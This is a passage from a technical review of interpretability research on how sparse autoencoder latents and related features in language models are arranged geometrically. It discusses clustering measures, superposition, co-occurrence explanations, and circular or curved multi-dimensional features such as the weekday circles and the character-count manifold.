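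An uneven spectrum is not evidence of clusters, because a smooth, elongated cloud has one too. To look for structure beyond elongation, Li and colleagues compared the entropy of the cloud with that of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. Entropy here measures how evenly the points spread out, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy possible for its covariance. They estimated the cloud's actual entropy from the distance between each direction and its k-th nearest neighbour, after reducing the data to 100 dimensions. They call the shortfall clustering entropy:

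clustering entropy = entropy of the matching Gaussian − entropy of the cloud

The measure is zero for a Gaussian cloud and positive for any other shape. Despite the measure's name, a positive value does not necessarily indicate clusters. Points spread evenly along an interval have no clusters but score about 0.18 nats.

Li and colleagues conclude that clustering is strongest in the middle layers, but they also report that clustering entropy is lower there. By their definition, a lower value means the cloud is closer to a Gaussian and so less clustered. The entropy results support the claim that the clouds are not Gaussian, but they are poor evidence of which layers cluster most.

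### The search for parallelograms

Li and colleagues also looked for structure on the smallest scale, among groups of four latents. In the classic example from word vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. If the steps point the same way but differ in length, the shape is a trapezoid. Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern might form one, with both parallel sides pointing from a country to its capital.

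One method takes the difference between every pair of directions and groups the differences with k-means. Each group should then correspond to one relation, such as "capital of". A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, most of them unrelated, so the method has to find a few meaningful groups among a very large number of irrelevant differences. When applied to decoder directions, it found mostly noise.

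To learn why, the researchers examined the model's activation vectors in an early layer for word pairs whose relation they knew. Even here, the four vectors from two pairs with the same relation were usually far from forming a parallelogram. The main axis of the differences between paired vectors reflected word length, which is irrelevant to the relation.

One such distractor can lower the cosine between two differences that share a relation. Suppose the first coordinate represents the "capital of" relation and the second changes by 0.3 for each letter of difference in length. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", and "Bern" is seven shorter than "Switzerland", so the differences are (1, −0.3) and (1, −2.1). Their cosine is 0.67, but it would be 1 without the second coordinate.

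Linear discriminant analysis removes such distractors by keeping the directions that best separate different relations, relative to the variation among pairs that share a relation. After this projection, the difference vectors formed much tighter groups, and the quadruplets came closer to parallelograms and trapezoids.

The clear parallelograms in the paper therefore appear among activation vectors after a supervised projection. Because the projection is fitted using the relation labels, it is guaranteed to tighten the parallelograms somewhat for the word pairs used in the fitting. Word pairs held out of the fitting would be a stronger test. Parallelograms might still exist among decoder directions, hidden by similar distractors, but the search found no evidence of them.

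### Blocks, density and topology

If latents fall into categories, a table of their cosine similarities, sorted by category, should show blocks of high values along the diagonal. *From Messy Shelves to Master Librarians* (Li, Baker et al., 2025) reports this pattern for five family relations in a synthetic toy model. The average cosine was about 0.72 within the nuclear-family and in-law categories and 0.18 between them. The vector for "uncle" was also close to a linear combination of those for "parent" and "sibling". The experiment covers only ten pairs of relations and uses data built from a family tree, so it illustrates block structure but does not show that language models have it.

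HDBSCAN clusters points without fixing the number of groups in advance. It finds dense regions of points, keeps the groups that persist as the required density rises, and leaves other points unassigned. *hdbscan is surprisingly effective at finding interpretable …* applied it to latents of GPT-2 Small. One group in layer 0 contains latents for "northern", "southern" and "Western". Other groups contain latents for different senses of the same word, such as a set of five in layer 5. Because HDBSCAN can leave latents unassigned, its groups are better evidence of local density than those from spectral clustering. However, selected examples don't show how many latents were assigned to a group at all.

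Topology offers a more direct test of whether groups are separate. The test connects every two points that are less than r apart and counts the connected pieces, a number known as Betti-0. At r = 0 each point is its own piece, and as r grows the pieces merge. The count stays the same over a long range of r if the clusters are well separated, but falls steadily if the points form a continuous cloud.

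In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this count to activation vectors for months, weekdays and chemical elements from three language models, and to the latent activations that an autoencoder computes from those vectors. They reduced each set to 50 dimensions with UMAP and clustered it with HDBSCAN. After sparse encoding, the number of clusters stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine combinations of model and concept, and the average Betti-0 within a cluster rose in seven. For months in Gemma 2 2B, the number of clusters fell from 21 to 18 and the average Betti-0 rose from about 19 to 22.

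These points are tokens in context, not decoder directions, so the clusters describe how the autoencoder rearranges its inputs. There are 17 to 22 clusters for 12 months, so they must also reflect something besides the month. In eight of the nine cases, the cluster centres moved closer together after encoding. These distances are less reliable than the cluster counts because they come from two separate UMAP fits, and UMAP does not preserve distances between groups.

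### Closeness by effect on the output

Two latents might also count as close if they change the model's predictions in the same way. The simplest version follows a latent's direct path to the output. Let U be the matrix that converts the final activation vector into logits, the scores of all possible next tokens. Ignoring later layers and normalisation, latent i adds Uvᵢ to the logits for each unit of activation. The cosine between two such effects is

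vᵢᵀGvⱼ / √((vᵢᵀGvᵢ)(vⱼᵀGvⱼ)), with G = UᵀU

This is the decoder cosine in a stretched space, where a dimension counts more if the output depends on it more. The stretching can change the cosine greatly. For example, the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a decoder cosine of 0.28. If G gives the first dimension 100 times the weight of the second, their effects have a cosine of 0.99. If the weights are swapped, the cosine is −0.97.

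Bricken and colleagues compared similarity of logit effects with similarity of activation, using latents from two one-layer models with different random seeds. They matched each latent with the one in the other model that fired most similarly, and the median activation correlation was 0.72. The logit effects agreed much less well. Two latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-effect correlation of only 0.23. Two latents that fire on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative logit-effect correlation.

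The disagreement came mostly from tokens that were unlikely to come next. Both PLOS ONE latents, for example, strongly raise the score of the full stop that follows, but they differ in their small effects on thousands of implausible tokens. Bricken and colleagues therefore weighted each latent's activation by its effect on the token that actually followed. By this measure, latents that fired together also tended to help predict the same tokens. Part of that agreement comes from the measure itself, because the weighted score is zero wherever the latent does not fire.

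In a deeper model, later layers can turn one latent's contribution into different effects in different texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this happens in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. In up to 64 contexts where each latent fires, they ran the rest of the model twice from the autoencoder's reconstruction, once with the latent and once without it, and recorded the change in the logits. The vector they removed always points along the latent's decoder direction, and they tested whether the logit changes also point in a consistent direction across contexts.

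The main statistic is the average cosine similarity, over all pairs of contexts, between the logit changes caused by removing a latent. It is 1 if removing the latent always shifts the logits in the same direction. When it is low, further tests check whether the changes lie along one axis with varying sign, cluster around several directions, or stay within a subspace of a few dimensions.

One set of latents came from a test of factual knowledge about cities and their countries. Among those with at least eight usable contexts, the outcomes were:

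| Autoencoder | Latents | One direction | Low-dimensional | Other structure | Diffuse or undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 12 | 6,620 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 11 | 718 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 3 | 1,211 |

Only 25 of 10,632 latents had a consistent direction of effect. However, the set is very broad. The selection procedure picked 12,900 ReLU latents, a fifth of the dictionary, and it is unlikely that so many specifically represent which country a city is in.

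A smaller set came from tasks whose answers depend on the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. Of 239 selections across four tasks and three autoencoders, three gave consistent directions, three gave low-dimensional subspaces, and the rest were diffuse or undefined. Yet these latents mattered to the model. Removing nine TopK latents together lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. Hoang and colleagues' explanation for the diffuse results is that a latent involved in copying has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

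They analysed latents one at a time and did not group them by effect, but their results pose a problem for any such grouping. If a latent's effect has no stable direction, its closeness to another latent's effect depends on the context, and an average over contexts may not match the closeness in any one of them.

### What each measure groups together

The measures produce different groups because they ignore different things:

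| Measure | Two latents are close if they | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | add similar vectors to the reconstruction | Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio |
| Co-activation in a block | occur in the same texts | latents for code and mathematics |
| Direct effect on logits | favor the same next tokens | base64 latents for letters and for digits |
| Use in the same task | are active whenever the model performs it | latents shared by copying and labelling tasks |

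The two base64 latents show that the measures can agree when joint firing is counted over whole strings but disagree when it is counted on single tokens. The latents lie close together in the dictionary and fire in the same strings. They also predict largely the same tokens, except that the latent for digits gives other digits a much lower score, because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. But the latents tend to alternate from token to token, so counting how often they fire on the same token would place them far apart.

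Latents can be grouped by task, regardless of topic. In Hoang and colleagues' TopK dictionary, the five latents selected for copying and the nine selected for a labelling task have four in common, a Jaccard similarity of 0.40. The tasks use randomly chosen words, so a common subject can't explain the overlap. None of the latents selected for either task was also selected for facts about cities.

More than one kind of closeness between latents may matter for steering a model by changing a single latent. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict how consistent a latent's effect would be and how far it would spread to unrelated latents. Across four language models, predictions based on decoder geometry, co-activation, direct effects on the logits and activation statistics were more accurate than those based on the frequency or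 strength of a latent's activations alone.

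## Why related features lie close together

Latents that fire in the same texts tend to have similar decoder directions. If overlap between feature directions only added noise, training should do the opposite and push these features apart, because features that fire together most often have the most chances to interfere. Absorption and hedging can produce some of this closeness inside the autoencoder, but related words also lie close together when researchers examine networks without an autoencoder.

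Overlap between feature directions can help when the features tend to occur together. In an example from Prieto and colleagues, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, so some leakage from "December" into the reading of "Christmas" is useful evidence. Many still treat overlap as noise. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), for example, treats a positive inner product between two feature directions as harmful, because one feature can then cause a false reading of the other.

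### Cross-talk that agrees with the signal

Their argument starts from a linear autoencoder with a tied readout, which estimates feature i as

f̂ᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Iᵢ, with Iᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ

Here fᵢ is the feature's deviation from its average, since the offset supplies the average. Whether the interference Iᵢ helps depends on the covariance matrix of the features, which describes how each pair varies together.

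1. The best linear autoencoder makes WᵀW a projection onto the m main components of the covariance matrix. These are the m uncorrelated patterns along which the feature values vary most.
2. If the covariance matrix has a rank of at most m, these patterns account for all the variation. The projection then leaves the feature values unchanged, so f̂ᵢ = fᵢ.
3. Substituting this into the formula gives Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ. The interference is proportional to the signal and supplies exactly the part that the feature's own term leaves out.

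Suppose twelve features stand for the months, and every text has a time of year t, counted in months. The feature for month k has the value cos(30°(k − t)), which is highest in texts about that month and lowest in texts about the opposite season. All twelve values depend on only two numbers, the cosine and sine of 30°t, so their covariance matrix has rank 2 and a plane is enough to store the values. The best directions are spaced 30° apart on a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6.

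In a text about December, the reading of the December feature is exact. The feature contributes 1/6 of that reading, and the other eleven months contribute 5/6. If these twelve features were uncorrelated and had equal variance, a linear decoder in a plane could not achieve an average R² above 1/6.

The arrangement fails when a feature appears without the features that usually accompany it. If December deviates from its average by 1 and no other month deviates, December's reading is only 1/6, and November and January each get a false reading of 0.14.

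Covariance matrices of real text have only approximately low rank, so the projection has an average squared error equal to the sum of the eigenvalues it leaves out. Some of this error appears as false readings of absent features. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress these false readings, so one network can use helpful overlap between features while filtering out harmful overlap.

Prieto and colleagues call a feature linearly superposed if it belongs to a set in superposition and a linear decoder can read it with an R² of at least 1 − ε, as with the twelve months in a plane. If only a non-linear decoder reaches that score, the superposition is non-linear, as with the earlier pair of rare features in opposite directions.

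### Why narrow layers and weight decay favor it

Filtering interference with a ReLU requires directions of length about one, because a shorter direction would shrink the signal. The squared entries of W then add up to about n, the number of features, whereas for a projection they add up to exactly m, the number of dimensions. These totals are 12 and 2 in the example with the months, and would be 10,000 and 200 for 10,000 features in 200 dimensions.

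Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, so it favors the projection. A narrow layer also favors the projection, because the filtering solution has to pack more features into each dimension. The projection is worthwhile only if the main components capture enough of the variation, because it discards the rest.

Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on twelve artificial features whose correlations form a circle, to see when each solution appears. A linear autoencoder learned the projection at every width. An autoencoder with a ReLU learned nearly the same circle at widths of up to five dimensions, and pairs of opposite directions at widths of six to ten. At twelve dimensions, it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

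Elhage and colleagues had also studied correlated features, but only in pairs. Prieto and colleagues explain that this setting did not reveal the effect because all the main components carry substantial variance, and projecting onto some of them makes the two features in a pair indistinguishable.

### A bag of words in a narrow layer

The main experiment uses real text but keeps the features known. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words, not counting common function words, in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. Each sample is a list of ones and zeros recording which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Prieto and colleagues call this setting bag-of-words superposition. They trained the tied ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on 1.6 million samples, which gave each word a direction wᵢ that they could inspect.

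With 200 dimensions, a UMAP plot of the directions had distinct groups for verbs, proper names, sports and other categories. The science group contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The grouping was weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. This agrees with the theory, although the researchers compared the plots by eye. Two other mapping algorithms also produced groups, so the grouping is less likely to be an artefact of UMAP, but these plots do not measure how much the grouping changes.

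Words that the autoencoder barely represented, with an R² below 0.3, still formed semantic groups, presumably because the autoencoder places a rare word along directions shared with more common, correlated words. A feature's position near related features is therefore no evidence that a network stores it accurately.

The months form a more specific shape, a circle. In the text, January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and the month data form a circle when plotted on their two main components. The learned directions of the months also formed a circle in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions. "Christmas" and "summer" aligned with the months they occur with, and when all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out.

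A linear decoder decoded the months with an R² of 0.98, and no month was perpendicular to the others, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition. But the score does not show that the overlap helps, because a frequent word with almost a whole dimension to itself would also be easy to decode linearly, even if its small overlaps with other words were useless.

Better evidence comes from comparing the readings of a word with and without its context. The readings for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 on held-out text, but near zero when each word was the only input. In 81% of the held-out samples containing "Beatles", the other words brought its reading closer to the correct value, and the proportion was the same for "Christmas". For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, the context helped in every sample. When the context suggested "Beatles" but the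 word was missing, the ReLU and a negative offset suppressed the false reading. Much of the layer's information about the word is thus inferred from the other words in the text, and the word is nearly lost when the text is unusual.

Most words in the vocabulary could not be read linearly. In the 800-dimensional autoencoder, with an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder. The other 5,405 presumably fell below the threshold with either decoder. Since 800 dimensions have room for 522 perpendicular directions, the count alone doesn't show that correlations made the 522 words linearly readable.

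Frequency also affects how long a group keeps its shape as the layer widens. The directions for the months became nearly perpendicular at a width where those for the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still formed an ordered arrangement. A single network can therefore contain both tight groups and almost independent directions.

### Similar circles with different causes

Some circles appear even when the inputs have no correlations that could produce them. To explain these circles, Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature lets a linear classifier detect whether a property is present, such as whether the token is "cat". A value-coding feature lets a linear readout recover a number, such as a city's latitude or the cosine of an angle. Plotting the sine of an angle against its cosine gives a circle, and plotting longitude against latitude gives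 a map, whether or not any features are in superposition.

They tested this with two tasks in which each input pair appeared only once, so that no two items were correlated:

- In modular addition, a network adds two integers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113.
- In the map task, a network receives two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and predicts which of eight compass directions relates them.

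Linear readouts trained on some of the cities' learned vectors predicted the coordinates of the rest with an average R² of 0.98. For modular addition, the sines and cosines of certain frequencies were linearly readable. The researchers then removed either these value-coding directions or everything else:

| Directions kept | Accuracy, map task | Accuracy, modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.9% | 100% |
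| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| All except the value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions but supported most of the performance. The networks therefore learned these shapes because the tasks require the numbers, not because the inputs occur together.

Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether the shape formed by a group of features matches the features' co-activation pattern. If it does not, correlations cannot explain the shape. A match is less informative in a language model. For example, the months occur together in a cyclic pattern, but the model may also need to compute which month comes five months after November, and either could produce the same circle. Removing the plane that contains the circle and then testing the model on month arithmetic would show whether the model uses the circle,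 but not why the circle first formed.

The distinction also affects how many dimensions a feature needs. Twelve one-dimensional month features can form a circle when a narrow layer compresses them, so the circle alone does not show that the model has a single two-dimensional feature for the time of year.

### Co-occurrence without a shortage of dimensions

Related words can also lie close together when a layer has plenty of room. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, study word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur together. The relevant statistic is

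Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

The matrix entry Mᵢⱼ is zero if words i and j occur independently and 0.67 if they occur together twice as often as chance. The embeddings use the leading eigenvectors of M, so the inner product of the vectors for words i and j approximates Mᵢⱼ.

For months i and j, Mᵢⱼ approximately depends only on the interval between them. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sines and cosines. The slowest pair completes one cycle per year and places the months on a circle, while faster pairs add smaller ripples. The predicted shapes matched those in word embeddings and in the internal representations of a large language model.

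Karkada and colleagues then deleted all the entries for pairs of months from M. In embeddings of 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August", so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to restore the missing entries. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

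This account resembles constructive interference, since both explain the geometry by the main components of co-occurrence data, but the two differ when the layer is wide. An autoencoder that reconstructs each word can give every word a perpendicular direction once it has enough dimensions, and the groups disappear. A word embedding must reproduce the similarities between words, so related words stay close even at full width. The deletion result still requires compression, because a full-width embedding would reproduce the deleted entries.

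### General and specific concepts

Related features may also lie close together because concepts form a hierarchy. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) start from the requirement that changing "bird" to "fish" should not change the probability that the output is about an animal. The vector for "bird" should therefore equal the vector for "animal" plus a refinement perpendicular to it. If the refinements for "bird" and "fish" are also perpendicular to each other and as long as the "animal" vector, the cosine between "bird" and "fish" is 0.5. Two latents that both absorb the "animal" direction would have the same cosine, so the dictionary alone is not enough to tell whether the network or the autoencoder added the shared part.

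Park and colleagues tested their theory on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, using vectors from the language model Gemma. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that their method covers only the unembedding layer, which converts activations into scores for the next token, and only concepts that a single token can express. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the predicted right angles and polytopes appear practically everywhere, even where the theory predicts they should not.

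Co-occurrence can produce the same pattern without any such function. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that M falls roughly exponentially with d, the number of steps between two words in the WordNet tree. For a small tree of organisms, their fitted curve is 1.967e^(−1.235d). "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, and "bird" and "flower" are four, so the fitted value is about twelve times as high for "bird" and "fish".

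They proved that the leading eigenvectors of such a matrix separate broad branches before fine ones. In the example, plants split from animals before birds split from fish. They then sampled many small trees from WordNet and compared the predicted eigenvectors with those of real word vectors. The two matched much more closely than they did with shuffled labels, both for word embeddings and for the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B.

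Nava and Wyart also repeated the right-angle test on vectors computed from the fitted curve alone. The difference between a child's vector and its parent's was nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector, as in Gemma, whereas pairs with a randomly chosen parent gave clearly different angles. The test therefore cannot show that the geometry exists to serve the function, though the model may still use the geometry. Nava and Wyart have not extended their theory to how transformers are trained.

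### Overlap as information about combinations

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, makes the stronger claim that overlap encodes how features combine and is not just a by-product of compression. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". Claflin distinguishes such combined meanings from co-occurrence.

To capture them, he added a component to a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 latents, trained on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. The component takes the latent activations and adds linear terms and pairwise products to the reconstruction. Training both parts together lowered the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162. In an earlier version, which trained the component after the autoencoder, the linear terms supplied 95.5% of the correction and the products 4.5%, so most of the gain does not require interactions between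 features.

The angles also provide little support for the claim. If overlap stored the interactions, giving them a separate component should bring the latents' directions closer to perpendicular, but Claflin reports that total overlap was similar to an ordinary autoencoder's. Intervening on one unit of the added component did change the model's word scores in a way that depended jointly on formality and emotion (p = 0.027). He had selected that unit from 7,500 for its sensitivity to the test sentences, so the result shows that such interactions may exist but does not show that the overlaps encode them.

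### Telling the explanations apart

Several causes may operate in the same model, and Shi and colleagues stress that correlation alone does not determine the geometry. Frequently co-active features may need separation or may help to reconstruct one another, depending on the data and the training objective. The explanations nevertheless make different predictions:

| Cause of closeness | Prediction |
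|---|---|
| Constructive interference | Closeness weakens in wider layers and with less weight decay; features are easier to read in their usual context than alone |
| An objective that reproduces co-occurrence | Closeness persists in wide layers |
| Use in a computation | The shape can appear without correlated inputs, and removing it damages the task |
| Stored interactions | Overlap predicts how two features combine, even among pairs that co-occur equally often |
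| The sparse autoencoder | Closeness changes with dictionary size or L0 while the network stays the same |

Researchers could directly test why related features lie close together by training language models that differ only in width or weight decay and measuring the angles between known features in each. They could also change how often certain words occur together in the training text. Deleting only the direct co-occurrences would not be enough, because other related words can restore the pattern.

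Until such tests exist, the bag-of-words autoencoder shows that correlations and compression are enough to produce groups and circles, but not that they cause them in language models. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct which words were present, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token and can discard words that do not help. Prieto and colleagues also found groups and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 16,000 words. But they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is nearly the same objective as the autoencoder's.

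Co-occurrence also means something different in the bag-of-words data than in a language model. One bag-of-words sample covers 20 lines or paragraphs, so "January" and "February" are often active in the same vector. In a language model, features interfere only if they are active in the same token's activation vector. The neighbouring base64 latents for letters and digits tend to be active on alternating tokens, so they can rarely help to reconstruct each other. A shared "base64" component is a more plausible reason for their closeness, and it could have come from either the network or the autoencoder.

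## Features with more than one dimension

The months can form a ring in a plane either because a narrow layer compresses twelve separate features into two dimensions, or because it takes two coordinates to describe a single feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) proposes a test for what counts as one feature, based on how the coordinates vary together.

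### A test for a single feature

They define a feature of dimension D as a function that gives a list of D numbers for every input in some set. Taken alone, this would let anyone join two unrelated one-dimensional features and call the pair two-dimensional. A candidate therefore fails the test, and is reducible, if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts a and b that meet at least one of these conditions:

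- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- Mixture: b is zero on a fraction of the inputs, which therefore lie in a flat piece of lower dimension, and all other inputs lie outside that piece.

If latitude and longitude vary independently across place names, they are two features. A code with one axis for each breed of dog is a mixture, because no two breeds occur together. Points spread evenly around a circle form neither two independent features nor a mixture. Their coordinates are not independent, because if one coordinate of a point on the unit circle is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8, and a similar dependence holds at every rotation. The points are not a mixture, because no straight line contains more than two of them, which is a negligible share.

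Real data never meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two indices:

S = min I(a; b), over all rotations

M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]), over all v and c

S is the smallest mutual information between the two parts, and a low value means the candidate is nearly separable. M is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a line (or a flat sheet, in higher dimensions), and a high value means the candidate is nearly a mixture. With ε = 0.1, an evenly filled circle has an M of about 0.22, with the best band running along the circle's edge.

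### Finding circles in a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder could represent a circle with two latents, but both would have to fire on almost every point. The sparsity term favors many latents spread around the circle, with few active at once. Neighbouring latents then have high cosines, so Engels and colleagues searched for multi-dimensional features in three steps:

1. Group the latents by the cosines between their decoder directions.
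2. Reconstruct the activation vectors using only the latents in one group, and skip inputs on which none of them fires.
3. Project the reconstructions onto pairs of principal components, and inspect the plots or compute S and M.

For GPT-2 Small, they divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected half of the groups. Three formed circles, one each for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. Ranked by S × (1 − M), these came 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000, although another way of combining the indices ranked the months 105th. In Mistral 7B, they looked through about 2,000 groups and found only the weekday and month circles.

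The indices rank known circles highly, but most of the other high-ranking groups have no clear interpretation. Engels and colleagues do not know whether they failed to interpret these groups, whether their clustering missed better ones, or whether such features are rare.

### Whether models use the circles

Calendar arithmetic prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", tested whether a model uses the circles. The prompts covered every starting day or month and every interval up to a full cycle.

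| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic.

For the other two models, the researchers took the five leading principal components at the token for the starting day and fitted a linear map from them to points on a unit circle, with the days in calendar order. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation vector, and usually more strongly than replacing all five components.

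The plane from the Mistral dictionary also shifted scores toward the new answer. In layer 8, the average score difference between the old and new answers was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with the fitted one, where negative values favor the new answer. When the researchers applied both layer-8 planes to layer 6, the dictionary's plane still gave a difference of −2.32, but the fitted plane had no effect (0.03).

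Two coordinates are therefore enough to carry the starting day into the calculation, though the model may add days without rotating the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represents cyclic concepts on a circle without using the circle to compute.

### Three counts of dimension

Engels and colleagues call the weekday circle two-dimensional because it spans two dimensions of the activation space (its span dimension). Others call it one-dimensional because a single angle locates any point on it (its intrinsic dimension). The number of latents is a third count, which describes the dictionary.

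| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Span dimension | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment along one direction | 1 | 1 | 1 is enough |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 2 with an offset, 3 without |
| Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | about 6 | 10 found |

The circle needs an offset or a third latent because latent activations cannot be negative. In a toy experiment by Engels and colleagues, an autoencoder with two latents used its decoder offset to shift the circle, while one with ten latents spread them around the circle and left the offset near zero. The third count therefore depends on dictionary size, even when the shape is the same.

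### A curve through six dimensions

The character count example comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026). In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict a line break when the next word will not fit. It receives tokens rather than letters, so it must work out how many characters the current line contains. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

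They then averaged the layer-2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages trace a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of the variance among them. The estimate of about six dimensions depends on that 95% threshold, since the remaining 5% of the variance lies in further dimensions.

Ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million follow the curve. One fires at counts of roughly 35–55 and the next at 45–65. The ranges widen as the count grows, and at most counts, two latents are active. Reconstructions from these latents stay close to the curve, with slight kinks at the decoder directions. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports latents with similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models.

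A linear readout after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. This score is consistent with a straight line, but also with a curve that advances steadily along one direction while twisting through others. Interventions show that the six-dimensional subspace affects the model's line-break predictions. At the end of a 42-character line, replacing the subspace's contents with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting the subspace had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break.

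One of the two reasons Gurnee and colleagues give for the extra dimensions is resolution. If 150 counts lay along a ray with equal gaps, the vectors for high counts would have to be far longer than those for low counts, and the model's normalisation would remove much of that difference. Vectors along a curve can have similar lengths and still be separated.

The other reason is comparison. Suppose the model represented both the count i and the line width k as angles, θᵢ and θₖ. An attention head could rotate one of them by a small angle φ and take the inner product

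cos(θᵢ + φ − θₖ)

which is largest when the count is slightly below the width. On a line, the inner product would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak near the boundary. Heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do something similar. Before a head's transformation, the vectors for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25; afterwards, it is nearly 1 for counts just below the width.

Fitting many positions into few dimensions also produces ripples in the cosines. On a simple closed curve in five dimensions, two points separated by an angle θ can have the cosine

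(1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ)/5

The cosine falls from 1 to 0 at 72° and to −0.25 at about 104°, then rises to 0.2 at 180°. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern among the average activation vectors and among the decoder directions of the ten latents. Two latents that respond to distant values can therefore have a positive cosine because they share a rippled curve.

### Sums of points from several manifolds

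An activation vector usually contains more than one feature. Bhalla and colleagues describe it as an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ pᵢ, with one point pᵢ from each active manifold Mᵢ

Only a few of the manifolds are active on any given input. Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle in the first two dimensions and past tense lies on a ray along the third. With Monday at angle zero, Tuesday contributes (0.62, 0.78, 0), past tense at strength 2 contributes (0, 0, 2), and x is their sum, (0.62, 0.78, 2).

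If every manifold is a ray, each point has the form pᵢ = fᵢwᵢ with fᵢ ≥ 0, and the sum is the same as in the linear representation hypothesis. The formal definition requires bounded manifolds, so each fᵢ must also have an upper limit. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to derive exact results and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

Superposition now means that the dimensions of the features' spans add up to more than m. To limit interference, Engels and colleagues require any unit vector in one feature's subspace to have only a small inner product with any unit vector in another's. They prove that exponentially many such subspaces fit into the layer, but the guaranteed exponent shrinks with the square of the features' dimension. If that bound is close to the true limit, training should strongly favor features whose spans have few dimensions.

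### Directions or manifolds

Researchers disagree about whether curved features refute the hypothesis that features are directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved features fall outside this hypothesis, because distances between points on a curve have meaning and the hypothesis is mainly about directions. They also argue that changing a single latent can push an activation off the curve instead of along it, and that geometric objects should replace individual directions as the basic units of interpretability.

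A defender of directions can reply that a circle is just two linear coordinates under a constraint:

x = cos θ · w₁ + sin θ · w₂

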